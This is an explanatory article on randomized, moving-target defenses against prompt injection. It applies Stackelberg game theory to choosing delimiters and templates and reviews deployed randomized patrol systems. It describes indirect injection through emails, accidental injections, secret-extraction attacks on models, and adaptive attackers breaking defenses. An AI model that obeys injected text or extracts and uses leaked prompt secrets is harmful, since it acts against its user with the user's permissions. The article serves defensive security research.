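# Randomized and Moving Target Defenses Against Prompt Injection

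## Prompt injection and defenses that change from request to request

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows the instructions in that text instead of those of the developer or the user. One family of defenses randomly changes part of the input each time the application calls the model, such as the strings that mark where an email begins and ends, so that an attacker cannot tailor the text to one fixed format. This is a form of moving target defense, an older computer security term for any scheme that keeps changing a system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date.

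Part of the appeal is the low overhead. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, measured an average overhead of 0.06 milliseconds per request for their version, which needs no retraining. Whether it adds much security is harder to say, and depends first on how the input is assembled.

### How an application assembles a prompt

For example, Dana, who runs a bakery, might ask an assistant that can read her inbox and send mail to summarize her latest message. The message is from her flour supplier. It says that Thursday's delivery will come on Friday and asks her to confirm with the warehouse by noon.

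The model's input, or prompt, has several origins here. The developer wrote standing instructions, called the system prompt, which describe the assistant's job and its tools. Dana typed her request. The application then fetched the email. It inserts the request and the email into a template, the fixed wording that holds everything together. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, describe the usual method as plain string concatenation: the software appends the data to the instructions, sometimes with delimiters around it, converts the result into tokens and sends them to the model. Tokens are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Writing ‖ for "followed by", the model receives

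system prompt ‖ Dana's request ‖ the supplier's email

as a single list of integers. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, pointed out that any difference between instructions and other text, delimiters included, ends up flattened into that list.

Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix does not work for language models. A developer can send a database its command and the user's values separately, and the database engine will never run a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only ever predicts the next token. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compare this with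 old telephone networks, which carried control tones and voices on the same line, so people who could imitate the tones made free calls. They think language models are worse off, because their equivalents of control tones and voices also share the same frequencies.

Model makers train chat models to respect built-in delimiters between instructions and data. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) notes that the choice of delimiters differs from model to model. This training makes a model tend to treat the email as data, but it can fail. For example, the supplier's "please confirm" is phrased as an instruction, but Dana asked for a summary, so the assistant should only report it. If the assistant writes to the warehouse instead, it has acted on a sentence that was meant for a human reader and not as an attack. Hines and colleagues call this an "accidental" injection.

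### Who supplies the text, and what they get to see

In a direct injection, the person using the application supplies the malicious text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, count jailbreaks, which aim to get around a model's safety rules, as a type of direct injection. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the model retrieves, such as an email or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the term. Dana is now the victim, and an attacker who has little more than her email address can get instructions to run in her session with her permissions.

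The two attackers also get different feedback. A direct attacker reads every reply and can try again seconds later. Someone who only sends Dana an email normally doesn't see the template, her request or the summary. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) models such an attacker, who can write anything into an email body or a file but cannot observe the user's prompt, the system prompt or the defense's settings. Such an attacker learns only from effects visible outside the system, such as receiving a reply.

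Other researchers assume a more capable indirect attacker. Shi and colleagues assume one who can query the model while preparing the injected text and who may know what the user usually asks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can watch a deployed agent's behavior from end to end and revise the injected text. A more capable attacker seems the right assumption for a commercial email assistant, since anyone who can open an account can study the product on their own inbox. Doing so reveals the design of a randomized defense, but not the random choice that will be used for Dana's request.

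Indirect injection now appears in real attacks. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Indirect injection also seems harder to stop than direct injection. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two figures come from different tests, so their ratio means little.

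### What the defender can change, and how often

The delimiters are the obvious part of the prompt to change from request to request. For Dana's request, Wang and colleagues' scheme, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, would draw a pair of delimiters at random from a list and place one before the email and one after it. It would then draw a template from a second list, write the chosen pair into it so that the instructions name the boundary, and join the pieces. Wang and colleagues reason that if an application always uses the same structure, an attacker can submit different inputs, watch the responses and gradually infer how the prompt fits together.

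Hines and colleagues insert a marker throughout the email's text instead of only at its ends, and suggest choosing both the marker and its positions at random. An application can also use a model to paraphrase the untrusted text, or encode the text in another alphabet, which changes the exact string but keeps the meaning of the supplier's message.

The last things a defense can vary are the model and its settings. Sending Dana's request to a different model changes the built-in delimiters along with everything else. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token, is a weaker defense. It makes the output more or less random but doesn't add a secret to the input, and Hines and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on how often injections succeeded.

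Timing matters as much as the choice of what to vary. If a developer picks a secret delimiter once, at launch, and a summary ever repeats it, attackers can use it in every later email. If the application changes the string every night, a leak is useful for at most a day. If it picks a new string for each request, a leaked string is already out of use. Picking a new string per request has a further advantage with email, because the sender must finish writing before Dana asks for her summary, and the application doesn't pick the string until she does.

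Some schemes make a new random choice for each request but choose from a fixed list. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling uses a list of 84 pairs, so a leaked pair will come up again. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) saw one pair appear eight times in 100 requests. Instead of using a list, they generate a new string for each request by hashing the time, a session identifier and a random number. Hines and colleagues propose choosing a new marker before every call to the model. If an application chooses only once per conversation, the secret stays the same throughout that conversation.

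### Judging a defense as if its design were public

A static attacker sends text written in advance, without regard to the defense. An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider adaptive attackers who also spend considerable resources. These attackers broke 12 published defenses, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

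Researchers disagree about what else "adaptive" includes. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defense's prompts and decision rules but has no access to the model's weights. He et al. instead distinguish attackers by their use of feedback, with a static attacker that never queries the target and an adaptive one that queries it repeatedly. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) combines the two usefully by treating the attacker as a learner with a limited budget, who starts with beliefs about the unknown parts of a system and updates them after each response. A defense can then slow the attacker's learning as well as block attempts. When a defense is redrawn for each request, the attacker can keep using what they learn about its design but not what they learn about a particular draw.

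Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows the whole system except the key, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to language models, He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows "all technical details of the defense except secret credentials", and Hines and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the entire system prompt has leaked. For Dana's assistant, this means an attacker who knows the source code, every template, every delimiter on the list and the probability of each, but not the draw for her request.

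This assumption is pessimistic about the average spammer, but there are practical reasons for it. Wang and colleagues published their code, which, as Dorzhiev and Liu note, includes the list of delimiters. An application can also replace a leaked random draw in microseconds, whereas someone has to devise a new design if the old one leaks.

Few evaluations match this standard exactly. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a defense that rewrites prompts according to a rule, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defense, those who know of it but not which rule it uses, and those who know the rule. Its experiments cover only unaware attackers, but the security of a randomized defense depends on how well it resists an attacker who knows everything except the outcome of the random draw.

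The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ all attempts

Papers apply this simple formula to very different sets of attempts. Wang and colleagues apply it to 1,200 attack samples from 12 known methods. Shi and colleagues search for the single most effective text and then apply the formula to 500 conversations not used in the search, which is a much tougher test. Definitions of success also differ. Hines and colleagues count only a complete takeover, so an attack fails if the summary mentions a stray instruction without obeying it. By that rule, a line in Dana's summary saying that the supplier wants a confirmation counts as a failed attack.

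The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported, from the published test results for Claude Opus 4.6, that a single attempt on a system with a graphical interface and no added safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. With a randomized defense, the per-attempt success probability is also an average over the defense's random draws.

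### The argument in five premises

The case for randomizing a prompt claims that it raises the attacker's cost at little cost to the user. It needs all of the following:

1. The attacker cannot predict the draw.
2. The draw does not leak while it is still in use.
3. The attack depends on the draw, so that text prepared for a different draw usually fails.
4. Attempts are limited, or each one costs the attacker something.
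5. The assistant still does its job.

Unpredictability is the easiest property to achieve. Entropy measures the attacker's uncertainty in bits, and a random choice among n equally likely values has log2(n) bits. Choosing from a list of 84 pairs gives about 6.4 bits. Drawing five characters independently from a set of 32 gives 25 bits, so a single guess has about a one in 34 million chance of being right. These figures assume a sound source of randomness. Dorzhiev and Liu concede that anyone who can read the time, the session identifier and the random number from a server's logs can rebuild their string, and they recommend adding a secret key.

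Leaks are a more serious worry, because the model has to see the secret to use it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker got Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to disclose every secret in their prompts, with Gemini and GPT doing so within ten rounds. A leaked secret is less useful to an attacker if it lasts for only one request. Dorzhiev and Liu found that a model still repeated fresh delimiters when asked, but the repeated string was useless for the next request.

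The weakest assumption seems to be that the attack depends on the draw. Willison mentioned random delimiters in 2023, and in the same post demonstrated an attack that didn't use delimiters. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked against prompt-based defenses and those that worked without them. If an email can steer Dana's assistant regardless of the strings around it, a longer string doesn't help. Wang and colleagues' model includes the chance that an attack succeeds after a wrong guess, which makes up nearly all of the risk once the list is long.

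Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. A low chance of success per attempt therefore protects Dana only if attempts are scarce or expensive, but an attacker can send many emails at little cost. Failed attempts can still expose the attacker if someone is watching, which is why David C advises developers to log failed tool calls as possible early signs of an attack. Nasr and colleagues apply a strict standard, giving no credit to a defense that an attacker can break with a day's computing on a cluster of rented processors.

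The last premise rules out defenses that stop attacks by making the assistant useless. An assistant that refuses to open the supplier's email has an attack success rate of zero, but it doesn't help Dana. He and colleagues therefore check whether the agent finishes the user's task during an attack, and whether it performs about as well as an undefended agent on clean inputs. Hines and colleagues found that encoding the untrusted text badly hurt GPT-3.5's performance, but not GPT-4's. When a defense picks templates at random, a good average can also hide one bad template, which a user who sends enough requests will eventually get.

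## The leader–follower game and the reason to randomize

Developers must choose a defense before an attack arrives, and an attacker can study that defense before writing the injected text. Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower observes it and responds. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, considers the model especially relevant to security when defenders can commit to a configuration before the attacker acts. The model also provides the basic argument for randomizing a prompt, because in many games the leader does best by committing to a set of probabilities for using each strategy.

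### Definition

Suppose the leader has m possible actions and the follower has n. When the leader plays action i and the follower plays action j, the leader receives a(i, j) and the follower receives b(i, j). A mixed strategy x gives the leader's actions the probabilities x₁, …, xₘ. The follower sees these probabilities but not the action that the leader will draw, so only expected payoffs matter:

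leader: A(x, j) = x₁·a(1, j) + … + xₘ·a(m, j)

follower: B(x, j) = x₁·b(1, j) + … + xₘ·b(m, j)

A best response to x is any action j that makes B(x, j) as large as possible. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, define a strong Stackelberg equilibrium by three conditions:

1. The follower has a best response ready for every mixed strategy the leader might choose.
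2. If several best responses tie, the follower picks the one that suits the leader best.
3. The leader, knowing this, chooses the x with the highest resulting payoff.

The rule that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor is mostly a technical convenience, because without it the leader's problem can lack a solution. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which ties go against the leader, and the leader's strategies approach a limit that none of them reaches. In practice, a leader can usually shift a little probability so that the follower strictly prefers the action the leader wants, and lose almost nothing by doing so.

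A leader–follower game is usually compared with a game in which both players move at once. The standard solution to the simultaneous game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

### A worked example

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains the value of commitment with the following game. The leader chooses the row, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

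| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the leader plays Up, because it gets more from Up than from Down whatever the follower does (1 rather than 0 if the follower plays Left, 3 rather than 2 if the follower plays Right). The follower can work this out, so it plays Left and the leader gets 1.

If the leader can commit to Down, the follower prefers Right, and the leader gets 2. The commitment has to be binding because once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would rather switch to Up and get 3. A follower who suspects this will go back to Left.

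A leader who can commit to probabilities does better still. Let p be the probability of Up. The follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so is willing to play Right as long as p is at most one half. The leader's payoff against Right is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which rises with p. The leader therefore does best by setting p to one half, for a payoff of 2.5. The follower is indifferent at exactly one half, so this result relies on the tie-breaking rule. Without the rule, the leader can play Up 49% of the time and get 2.49, or 49.9% of the time and get 2.499.

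The same reasoning solves larger games. For each action of the follower, the leader finds the best mixed strategy among those that make this action a best response, and then picks the best of these strategies. In the example, the leader gets at most 1 when Left is a best response, which requires p of at least one half, and at most 2.5 when Right is. Each of these subproblems is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2006. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game seems to be much harder, and nobody knows an efficient method.

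Commitment never hurts a leader who can randomize. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium or any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator sends both players signals about what to play. In the Nash case, the leader can always commit to the strategy from a Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium action is then still a best response, and if the follower breaks a tie by choosing a different one, the tie-breaking rule ensures that the leader does at least as well.

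The proof doesn't apply to a leader who must commit to one fixed action. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who announces "rock" loses every time. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in two-player games without degenerate ties, if the leader's best commitment is a single fixed action, then that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. So in such games, whenever commitment gets the leader more than every Nash equilibrium would, the best commitment is random.

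### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The simplest model of prompt injection is zero-sum: the attacker wants the attack to succeed and the defender wants it to fail by the same amount. For such games John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Writing y for a mixed strategy of the follower, it says that

max over x of min over j of A(x, j) = min over y of max over i of A(i, y).

The left side is the most the leader can guarantee when the follower sees x and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest payoff the follower can hold the leader to when the leader gets to reply. Since the two are equal, moving first neither helps nor hurts a leader who can randomize. The common value is the minimax value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero, and the leader secures it by announcing that it will play each move with probability one third.

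In a zero-sum game, a leader confined to one fixed action may get less than the minimax value, and the only benefit of randomizing is to recover that shortfall. Suppose an application has two templates and an attacker has two texts that succeed at the following invented rates.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | 80% | 10% |
| Template B | 10% | 40% |

Let p now be the probability of template A. Text 1 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.7p and text 2 with probability 0.4 − 0.3p. The attacker uses whichever text is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by making the two probabilities equal, at p = 0.3. The next table compares this with other choices and shows what happens if the attacker can see which template the application has drawn before picking a text.

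| Defender's choice | Success rate if the attacker sees only the probabilities | Success rate if the attacker sees the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% | 80% |
| Always B | 40% | 40% |
| A and B equally often | 45% | 60% |
| A 30% of the time, B 70% | 31% | 52% |

The right mixture cuts the attacker's success rate from 40% to 31%. Choosing between the templates with a fair coin raises it to 45%, because the weak template is used too often. The theorem guarantees only that some mixture is at least as good as the best fixed template, so a developer who adds a poor template for variety can make the application less safe.

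Randomizing also helps only if the attacker has to choose between texts. If the attacker finds a third text that succeeds 40% of the time against both templates, no mixture does better than always using B.

Real payoffs aren't exactly zero-sum. Some templates may produce worse summaries, which lowers the defender's payoff without changing the attacker's. The defender can add this loss to the expected damage, because a loss that depends only on the template doesn't affect which text the attacker prefers. The attacker's effort matters more. If a damaging attack takes more effort than a harmless one, the defender may gain by leaving the harmless one slightly more attractive, much as the leader in Conitzer's game gains by keeping the follower on Right.

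### When it doesn't matter whether the attacker is watching

A defender often can't tell whether an attacker has studied the defense. Korzhyk and colleagues asked when this makes no difference in security games, a class of models that police at Los Angeles airport used to place checkpoints. In these games, an attacker chooses a target, and a defender with limited resources chooses which targets to cover. Whichever target is attacked, the defender would rather it were covered and the attacker would rather it weren't, but the payoffs need not be zero-sum.

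Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if the attacker attacks only one target and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of that group. The defender can then play the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The defender also can't pick the "wrong" Nash equilibrium, because in security games any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

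Their counterexamples show what goes wrong otherwise. In one, a single patrol must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or two other targets that the attacker doesn't want. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the target is covered and 9 if it isn't, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 if covered and −3 if not. Covering the pair half the time leaves target 1 just attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, which gives the defender 9.5. If the attacker can't see the patrol schedule, covering the pair less often doesn't affect the attacker's choice. In equilibrium, the defender then always covers the pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

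Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each setting of their parameters. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even when patrols couldn't split up their targets. It failed much more often when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once.

Defending a prompt isn't quite a security game, because a delimiter doesn't "cover" some attack texts and leave the rest uncovered. But when the payoffs are close to zero-sum, the minimax theorem supports the same conclusion without any conditions on patrols.

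### The game applied to a prompt

For Dana's email assistant, the moves come in this order:

1. The developer writes the lists of delimiters and templates and fixes the probability of each combination.
2. The attacker, who may have read the code, writes an email and sends it.
3. Dana asks for a summary, and the application draws a combination.
4. The model reads the assembled prompt, and the attack succeeds or fails.

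The developer is the leader, and the list of probabilities is the mixed strategy. The attacker is the follower, and the possible actions are all the texts an email could contain. If the payoff is whether the attack works, the attacker's expected payoff is the per-attempt success probability. At equilibrium, the developer chooses the probabilities that minimize the success probability of the attacker's best text. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) uses the same framework for moving target defenses in general, in a repeated game where the defender declares a strategy in advance and the attacker responds to it.

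The game fits prompts unusually well in two ways. The leader's commitment is binding because software draws from the distribution on every request and won't switch to Up at the last moment. The follower also can't see the draw, as the model requires, because it hasn't happened yet at step 2.

The leader–follower game fits prompt injection less well when it has to be solved, because the linear programs need one constraint for each possible attack, and no one can list every email. Lin and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a finite problem, placing sensors on a network. Finding the attacker's best route is an easy shortest-path problem if the attacker sees the actual placement, but it is NP-hard if the attacker sees only the probabilities, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The attacker can't evaluate each link separately because one hidden random placement affects detection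 along the whole route.

Nobody can therefore compute the equilibrium for a real assistant. Researchers can only search for strong attacks, and the best one they find gives a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve. This is the theoretical reason to prefer adaptive attackers in evaluations. A test on a fixed set of attacks, like the one by Wang and colleagues, measures the defense against only some of the follower's actions, which may not include the best response.

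### If the attacker sees the draw

Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixed strategy is different from choosing at random which fixed action to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees which action was drawn and responds to it. The leader's expected payoff is then an average of the payoffs from the fixed commitments, which can't exceed the best of them. In the 2×2 game, a leader who tosses a visible coin gets 1 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.5, while always committing to Down gives 2.

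The last column of the template table shows the same loss. If the attacker sees the draw, the mixture that was best while the draw stayed hidden lets 52% of attacks through, whereas always using template B lets 40% through. A leak can therefore make a randomized application less secure than a fixed one. If all the options are equally strong, a randomized application with a leaked draw does no better than a fixed one.

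Lin and colleagues give an example that measures the value of secrecy. A defender has one perfect sensor to place on one of two routes, each leading to its own target. The defender gets 1 for each intruder caught and −1 for each one who gets through. An attacker who sees where the sensor is uses the other route, so the defender gets −1. If the attacker knows only that each route has the sensor half the time, both routes seem worth trying, and the attacker sends an intruder down each. The sensor catches one and misses the other, so the defender gets 0. Hiding the sensor's location therefore raises the defender's payoff by 1, even though the attacker knows everything else.

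*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) argues that followers in practice more commonly observe a realized action than a mixed strategy. That is plausible for a guard's position or a firewall setting, which stays in place long enough for an attacker to observe it. It also seems right for a delimiter that the application keeps for a day or a whole conversation, but wrong for one that it redraws for each request.

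In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) treat the visible case as the pessimistic one, in which a leak or an insider has broken the defender's secrecy. They consider only fixed placements of intrusion detectors because, they say, companies often find randomized responses hard to implement. An application that assembles prompts in code doesn't have this difficulty.

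### If the attacker doesn't know the probabilities

An attacker may also know less about the defense than in this model. In a zero-sum game, this can't hurt the defender. The minimax strategy caps the success rate of every text, so an attacker who guesses or copies an old attack from the internet does no better than one who has read the code. In the template example, no choice between texts 1 and 2 succeeds more than 31% of the time.

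In other games, the follower's ignorance can hurt the leader. In the 2×2 game, a follower who can't see the commitment may expect the leader to play Up, and so play Left. A leader committed to the even mixture then gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 from simultaneous play. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the follower observes the leader's probabilities with some chance q and otherwise sees nothing. This is the Stackelberg game when q is 1 and the simultaneous game when q is 0. If a follower who sees nothing plays Left, the even mixture gives the leader 2.5q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 2q. That is more than the 1 from simultaneous play when q exceeds one quarter, so the even mixture can be the better choice even if the follower probably won't see it.

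Attackers can also see the probabilities and still fail to choose the best response. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) replaces the perfect follower with one who plays action j with probability proportional to e^(λB(x, j)). At λ = 0 this follower picks at random. As λ grows, the follower's behavior approaches a best response, and the leader's optimal payoff approaches that of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. But for any finite λ, the exact equilibrium strategy can be fragile. In the 2×2 game, the even mixture leaves such a follower indifferent, so Left and Right are equally likely and the leader gets 1.5 instead of 2.5. With λ = 10, playing Up only 40% of the time makes Right clearly better for the follower and raises the leader's payoff to about 2.16.

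Some defenses deliberately keep the attacker ignorant or mistaken. Kouam and Rass compare an attacker who sees the detectors, one with probabilistic beliefs about them, and one who knows nothing and assumes every placement is equally likely. They regard the last as the defender's best case. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), the defender goes further and shows the attacker a false picture of where the defense is weak. In this model, the misled attacker loses the advantage of having many combinations of skills to attack with.

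These gains exist in the models, but they depend on keeping the design secret, and a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked random draw. It therefore seems better to choose probabilities that still work when the attacker knows them, and to treat any confusion the attacker has as a bonus.

### If the payoffs are unknown

Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the attacker needs to know only the defender's probabilities and the attacker's own goals. The defender must know the attacker's goals to predict the attacker's response. An attacker who has Dana's address might want her assistant to forward invoices, send spam or only add a false line to a summary, and the best text for one goal may work poorly for another.

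In principle the defender can list several types of attacker, give each a probability and optimize against the whole set. This is a Bayesian game, and finding the best commitment in it is NP-hard even when all the actions fit in a table. Korzhyk and colleagues add that no good approximation is possible in general unless P = NP.

The defender can instead assume the worst and choose the probabilities that limit the damage whatever the attacker wants. This works without a theory of the attacker's motives, but the defender may end up guarding against an attack that the attacker doesn't want to make. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the cautious strategy is to guard target 2, which ensures a payoff of at least −2. The attacker prefers target 1 regardless, so the cautious defender gets −1. A defender who knew this would have guarded target 1 and got 0. A developer makes the same mistake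 by picking templates that resist data theft when the attackers only want to send spam.

Even with a single agreed goal, someone defending prompts doesn't know the success rates in the table, because they depend on attacks that nobody has found yet. Probabilities tuned to last year's attacks can be as bad as the fair coin was. The safest case is a list whose entries differ only in characters the attacker has to guess. Every success rate then depends only on whether the guess was right, so the entries are interchangeable and equal probabilities are optimal. Templates with different wording aren't interchangeable, so their probabilities have to come from measurements.

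### A different game for conversations

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, also model attacks on language models as a leader–follower game, in their case jailbreaking over several turns of a conversation. But their defender leads anew in every round, committing to a response such as accepting, rejecting or redirecting the request. The attacker reads the actual reply and writes the next prompt. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other ending gives both 0.

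This is a game of perfect information, so both players know the whole conversation. Equilibrium is defined by working backward from the end, with the defender choosing one specific reply at each point. The model has no hidden random draw, so the argument for randomizing doesn't apply. By Conitzer's reasoning, a defender who chose replies at random would get only an average of the fixed replies' payoffs.

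The defender benefits from looking ahead, because a polite redirection may avoid an immediate jailbreak but still give the attacker material for the next attempt. Han and Zhu can't solve the full game because the space of prompts is unbounded, so they built a "Purple Agent" that simulates an attacker's search from the current point in the conversation. It stores prompts that led to real or simulated jailbreaks and blocks new prompts with similar meanings. The goal is a local equilibrium, where the current prompt is safe and few nearby prompts would cause a jailbreak.

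In 100-round tests, an attacker who concentrated on promising paths averaged 46.4 jailbreaks against an undefended DeepSeek-V3 and 17.7 against the Purple Agent. With Llama-3.1-70B, the average fell only from 33.8 to 27.2. The agent rehearses the same kind of search that the attacker uses, so these figures may overstate how well it would do against someone who searches differently. They are evidence about planning ahead, not about whether secret delimiters work.

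Some attacks combine features of both games. A user who attacks a chatbot directly reads every reply, like Han and Zhu's attacker. If the application keeps one delimiter for the whole conversation, a reply that repeats the delimiter reveals it to the user. When the application draws a new delimiter before every call, the user knows only the probabilities for the next draw.

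## What deployed randomized patrols have shown

Since 2007, police, air marshals and the US Coast Guard have used leader–follower games to schedule patrols. Their opponents can watch the patrols for weeks before choosing where to strike, much as an attacker can study an email assistant before writing to Dana. The patrols offer some rare field evidence of what happens when a defender commits to a set of probabilities but keeps each random choice secret.

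### How a security game works

In the security games mentioned earlier, an attacker picks one target and a defender has too few guards to cover them all. Each player has two payoffs for each target, one if a guard is there and one if not. A key assumption, according to the survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), is that nothing else affects the payoffs. If the attacker strikes terminal 1, the payoffs are the same whether another guard was at terminal 2 or terminal 3.

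This assumption makes large games much easier to solve. Three guards can cover ten sites in 120 different combinations, but Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, in *IRIS*, point out that the defender can work with ten numbers instead. These are the coverage probabilities, where c(t) is the chance that a guard covers target t. If guards can go anywhere, the coverage probabilities add up to the number of guards. An attack on target t then gives each player, on average,

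c(t) × payoff if covered + (1 − c(t)) × payoff if uncovered.

Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. Taking two of those targets and a single guard gives a smaller game:

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | −1 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Major | −2 | −10 | −5 | 10 |

Let c be the probability that the guard is at the major target. The attacker's expected payoff is 10 − 15c from attacking the major target and 6c − 4 from attacking the minor one. These payoffs are equal when c is two thirds, where both are 0.

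If c is below two thirds, the attacker strikes the major target and the defender gets less than −4.67. If c is higher, the attacker strikes the minor target and the defender gets −1 − c, which gets worse as c rises. The defender therefore does best by guarding the major target two thirds of the time, for a payoff of −1.67. As before, this relies on the attacker breaking a tie in the defender's favor.

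Always guarding the major target is the best fixed choice and gets the defender −2. The best randomized patrol improves on that by only a third of a point. Choosing a target by fair coin toss is far worse, because the attacker then strikes the major target and the defender gets −6. Most of the benefit in this game comes from guarding the right target rather than from being unpredictable.

### Five deployments

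*AI for Social Impact* (2020), a review by the research group behind most of these systems, describes ARMOR as the first deployed use of game theory for operational security, as far as the group knows. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that police at Los Angeles airport began using it in August 2007 to choose which roads into the airport would have checkpoints, and in November to choose which terminals the dog units would patrol. The model includes several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and its own probability of occurring. Each type observes how likely the police are to put a checkpoint on each road, then either attacks by the road that is best for it or stays away.

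IRIS assigns air marshals to flights. It has to respect practical limits, such as a marshal needing to be in a city before boarding a flight there. The attacker again knows the probabilities and picks the best flight. Supplying the payoffs was a problem, because a week of flights in one region would have needed 10,284 of them, as Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) report in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. They instead calculated the payoffs from general attributes of flights, which cut the entries to 114.

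The Coast Guard has used PROTECT in the port of Boston since April 2011. It randomizes each patrol's route, its start time and what the crew does at each stop. The model in *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) does not assume a perfectly rational attacker. It assumes the imperfect follower described earlier, who usually picks better targets but sometimes errs, and sets the parameter λ to 1.5. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with a λ of 0.5 chooses almost at random, and one with a λ of 4 nearly always picks the best target.

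TRUSTS (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) schedules ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, where passengers must buy a ticket by law but nothing physically forces them to. The "attackers" are ordinary riders, who in the model evade the fare if the expected penalty is less than the $1.50 ticket price.

PAWS plans patrols for rangers looking for poachers and their snares. Its designers model poachers' habits statistically because, as Sinha and colleagues note, poachers can't be expected to be completely strategic. In *Deploying PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) list what they had to add before rangers could use the system regularly, including ridgelines and uncertainty about where the animals are.

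### What the simulations found

Jain and colleagues used the payoffs from four of ARMOR's real dog-patrol problems to compare its schedules with ones that treated all terminals equally. With six dog units, the equal schedules gave the defender an average payoff of −1.47. ARMOR's schedules gave 1.11 with only three units and 4.41 with six. In a similar test of IRIS, with real flight data but invented payoffs, equal probabilities did 19% worse than IRIS's schedules in the largest region.

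These simulated comparisons use the same attacker behavior and payoffs as the optimizer, so the optimized schedule can't score worse than the alternatives. They are useful for estimating how much there is to gain if the experts' payoffs are right, but they don't test whether those payoffs are right.

Comparing ARMOR with the airport's old schedules is more informative about randomness itself. Officers used to rotate the checkpoints with some random changes, but never put one on the same road two days running, so anyone who saw a checkpoint on Monday knew that road would be clear on Tuesday. Jain and colleagues simulated attackers who watched for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns. The attackers did better against a rotating schedule, and against a random one with the no-repeats rule, than against ARMOR's schedule.

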